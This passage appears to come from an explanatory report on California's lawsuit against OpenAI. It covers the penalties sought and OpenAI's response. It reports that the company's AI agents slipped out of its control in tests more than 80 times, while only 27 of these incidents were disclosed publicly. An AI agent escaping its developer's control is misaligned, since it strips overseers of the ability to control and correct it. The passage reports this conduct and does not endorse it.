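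The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state's investigators that its agents had slipped out of its control in tests more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. California wants the court to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the practices in question. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The penalty would be about $265,000 if the court counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation, but far larger if it counted each person OpenAI misled.

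Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames OpenAI's poor security. That argument combines the two readings of July, since a company is more clearly at fault for a badly run test if others had warned it what might happen. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That response may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals, but it also makes it harder to call the attack a surprise.
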